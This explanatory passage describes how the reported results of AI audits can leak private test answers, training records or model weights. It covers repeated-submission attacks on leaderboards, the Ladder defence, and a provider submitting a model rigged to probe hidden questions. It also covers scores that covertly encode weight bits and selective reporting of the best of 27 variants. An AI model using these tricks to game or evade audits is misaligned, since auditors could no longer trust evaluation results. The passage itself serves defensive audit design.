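The result of an audit is also an output, and it can leak the test, the model or the training data. Suppose a private test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the enclave reports exact accuracy. A participant who knows the questions but not the answers submits a set of guesses and scores 71.4%. They then change one guess and resubmit. If the score rises to 71.5%, the new answer is right, and if it falls to 71.3%, the old answer was right. Repeating this for each question reveals the whole answer key in about 1,000 submissions.

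In a double-blind audit, the provider doesn't know the questions, but it can still probe for their content. It could submit a version of its model that answers wrongly whenever a question mentions a particular poison. If accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points, at least three questions mention that poison.

An auditor can extract secrets in a similar way. Suppose the average loss over 1,000 patient records is 2.0000, and the average over the same records without Ana's is 2.0019. Ana's record then has a loss of about 0.10 (2,000 − 999 × 2.0019), which suggests that the model trained on it. Hidden audit code could leak secrets more directly by encoding a few bits of the weights in the digits of a supposed accuracy score. Limiting the code to a list of approved functions wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the encoding requires only ordinary arithmetic.

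Rounding the score makes single changes harder to detect. If the enclave rounds to whole percentages, 71.3% and 71.4% both appear as 71%. But a participant can change several answers until the displayed score is about to change. The display shows 71% at 714 correct answers and 72% at 715 (if halves round up), so the participant can again detect one more correct answer.

Limiting the number of submissions slows the participant down. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much someone can gain without changing answers one by one. It studies competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants submit predictions for a hidden answer key. The attacker submits random sets of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score better than 50%, and takes a majority vote on each question. Each kept set agrees with the key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

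On a test with 4,000 questions, combining 1,000 random submissions should produce a set of answers that scores about 61%, even though the attacker has learned nothing about the subject. Combining ten would produce a score of only about 51%. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which is precise enough to show a change of one answer on this test (0.00025).

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by more than a set step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best score so far is 71%. Submissions that score 64%, 71.3% and 71.9% all get the reply "71%". One that scores 73.2% gets "73%", and a later submission has to beat 74% to change the score again. The displayed score can change at most about 100 times, however many submissions the participant makes.

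For k submissions and n test questions, the Ladder's largest error is at most proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3). Under the attack, the error of ordinary scoring is at least proportional to √(k/n). Going from 1,000 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the Ladder's bound by 1.1 and the bound for ordinary scoring by 3.2. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings barely changed, so honest participants would have lost little.

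Participants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, each with its own previous best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions must grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same accuracy. The Ladder also needs a record of earlier results, whereas Schnabl and colleagues start each audit in an empty enclave and publish the result. An enclave could look up earlier results in the public log, but it would have to identify different versions of a model from the same provider.

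A complete log would also expose selective reporting. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite evidence that one developer tested 27 private variants of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best result.

The Ladder keeps scores reliable but doesn't guarantee that a particular answer or record stays secret. A submission just below the next step can still reveal whether one more answer is right. When an audit reports statistics about real training records, differential privacy gives stronger protection, though each result uses up some of the privacy budget for those records.

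### When the audited system changes

An audit result applies only to the system the auditor tested. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article about AVERI's proposed standards, warns that a model's risks may change when its developer changes the system prompt. Leakage may change too. A new prompt may contain a new secret, and switching from greedy decoding to ordinary sampling can expose passages that the first audit missed. If the provider adds logit bias to a service that already returns log-probabilities, callers may be able to compute the model's last layer, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

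Attestation can record some of these changes.

| Change | What attestation can record |
|---|---|
| New weights | A different hash, even if only one bit has changed |
| New system prompt | A different hash, if the signed statement covers the prompt |
| New decoding settings | Fixed settings in the measured software, or the range that callers may choose from |
| New interface options, such as log-probabilities | The program inside the enclave that accepts or refuses them |
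| New batching or padding outside the enclave | Nothing |
| New documents or tools that the model can consult | Nothing, unless the enclave also hashes what it receives |

A changed hash shows that something is different but not whether the difference matters. Repeating the full audit after every small correction would be expensive, and the scores would reveal a little more each time. A provider could instead run a short set of leakage tests after each change and a full audit after retraining or a change to the interface.

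Customers of the main commercial services can't yet make this comparison. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that an enclave could prove which model produced an answer, but none of the four vendors it examines offers this proof through its interface. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an alternative called SVIP, which turns a model's internal values into a signal that identifies the model behind each answer. That signal would be another output for an auditor to test for leakage.

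An audit can also go out of date even if nothing in the system has changed, because attacks improve. If an audit used random-token canaries and found nothing, its signed report would still pass every cryptographic check after better canaries exposed a leak.
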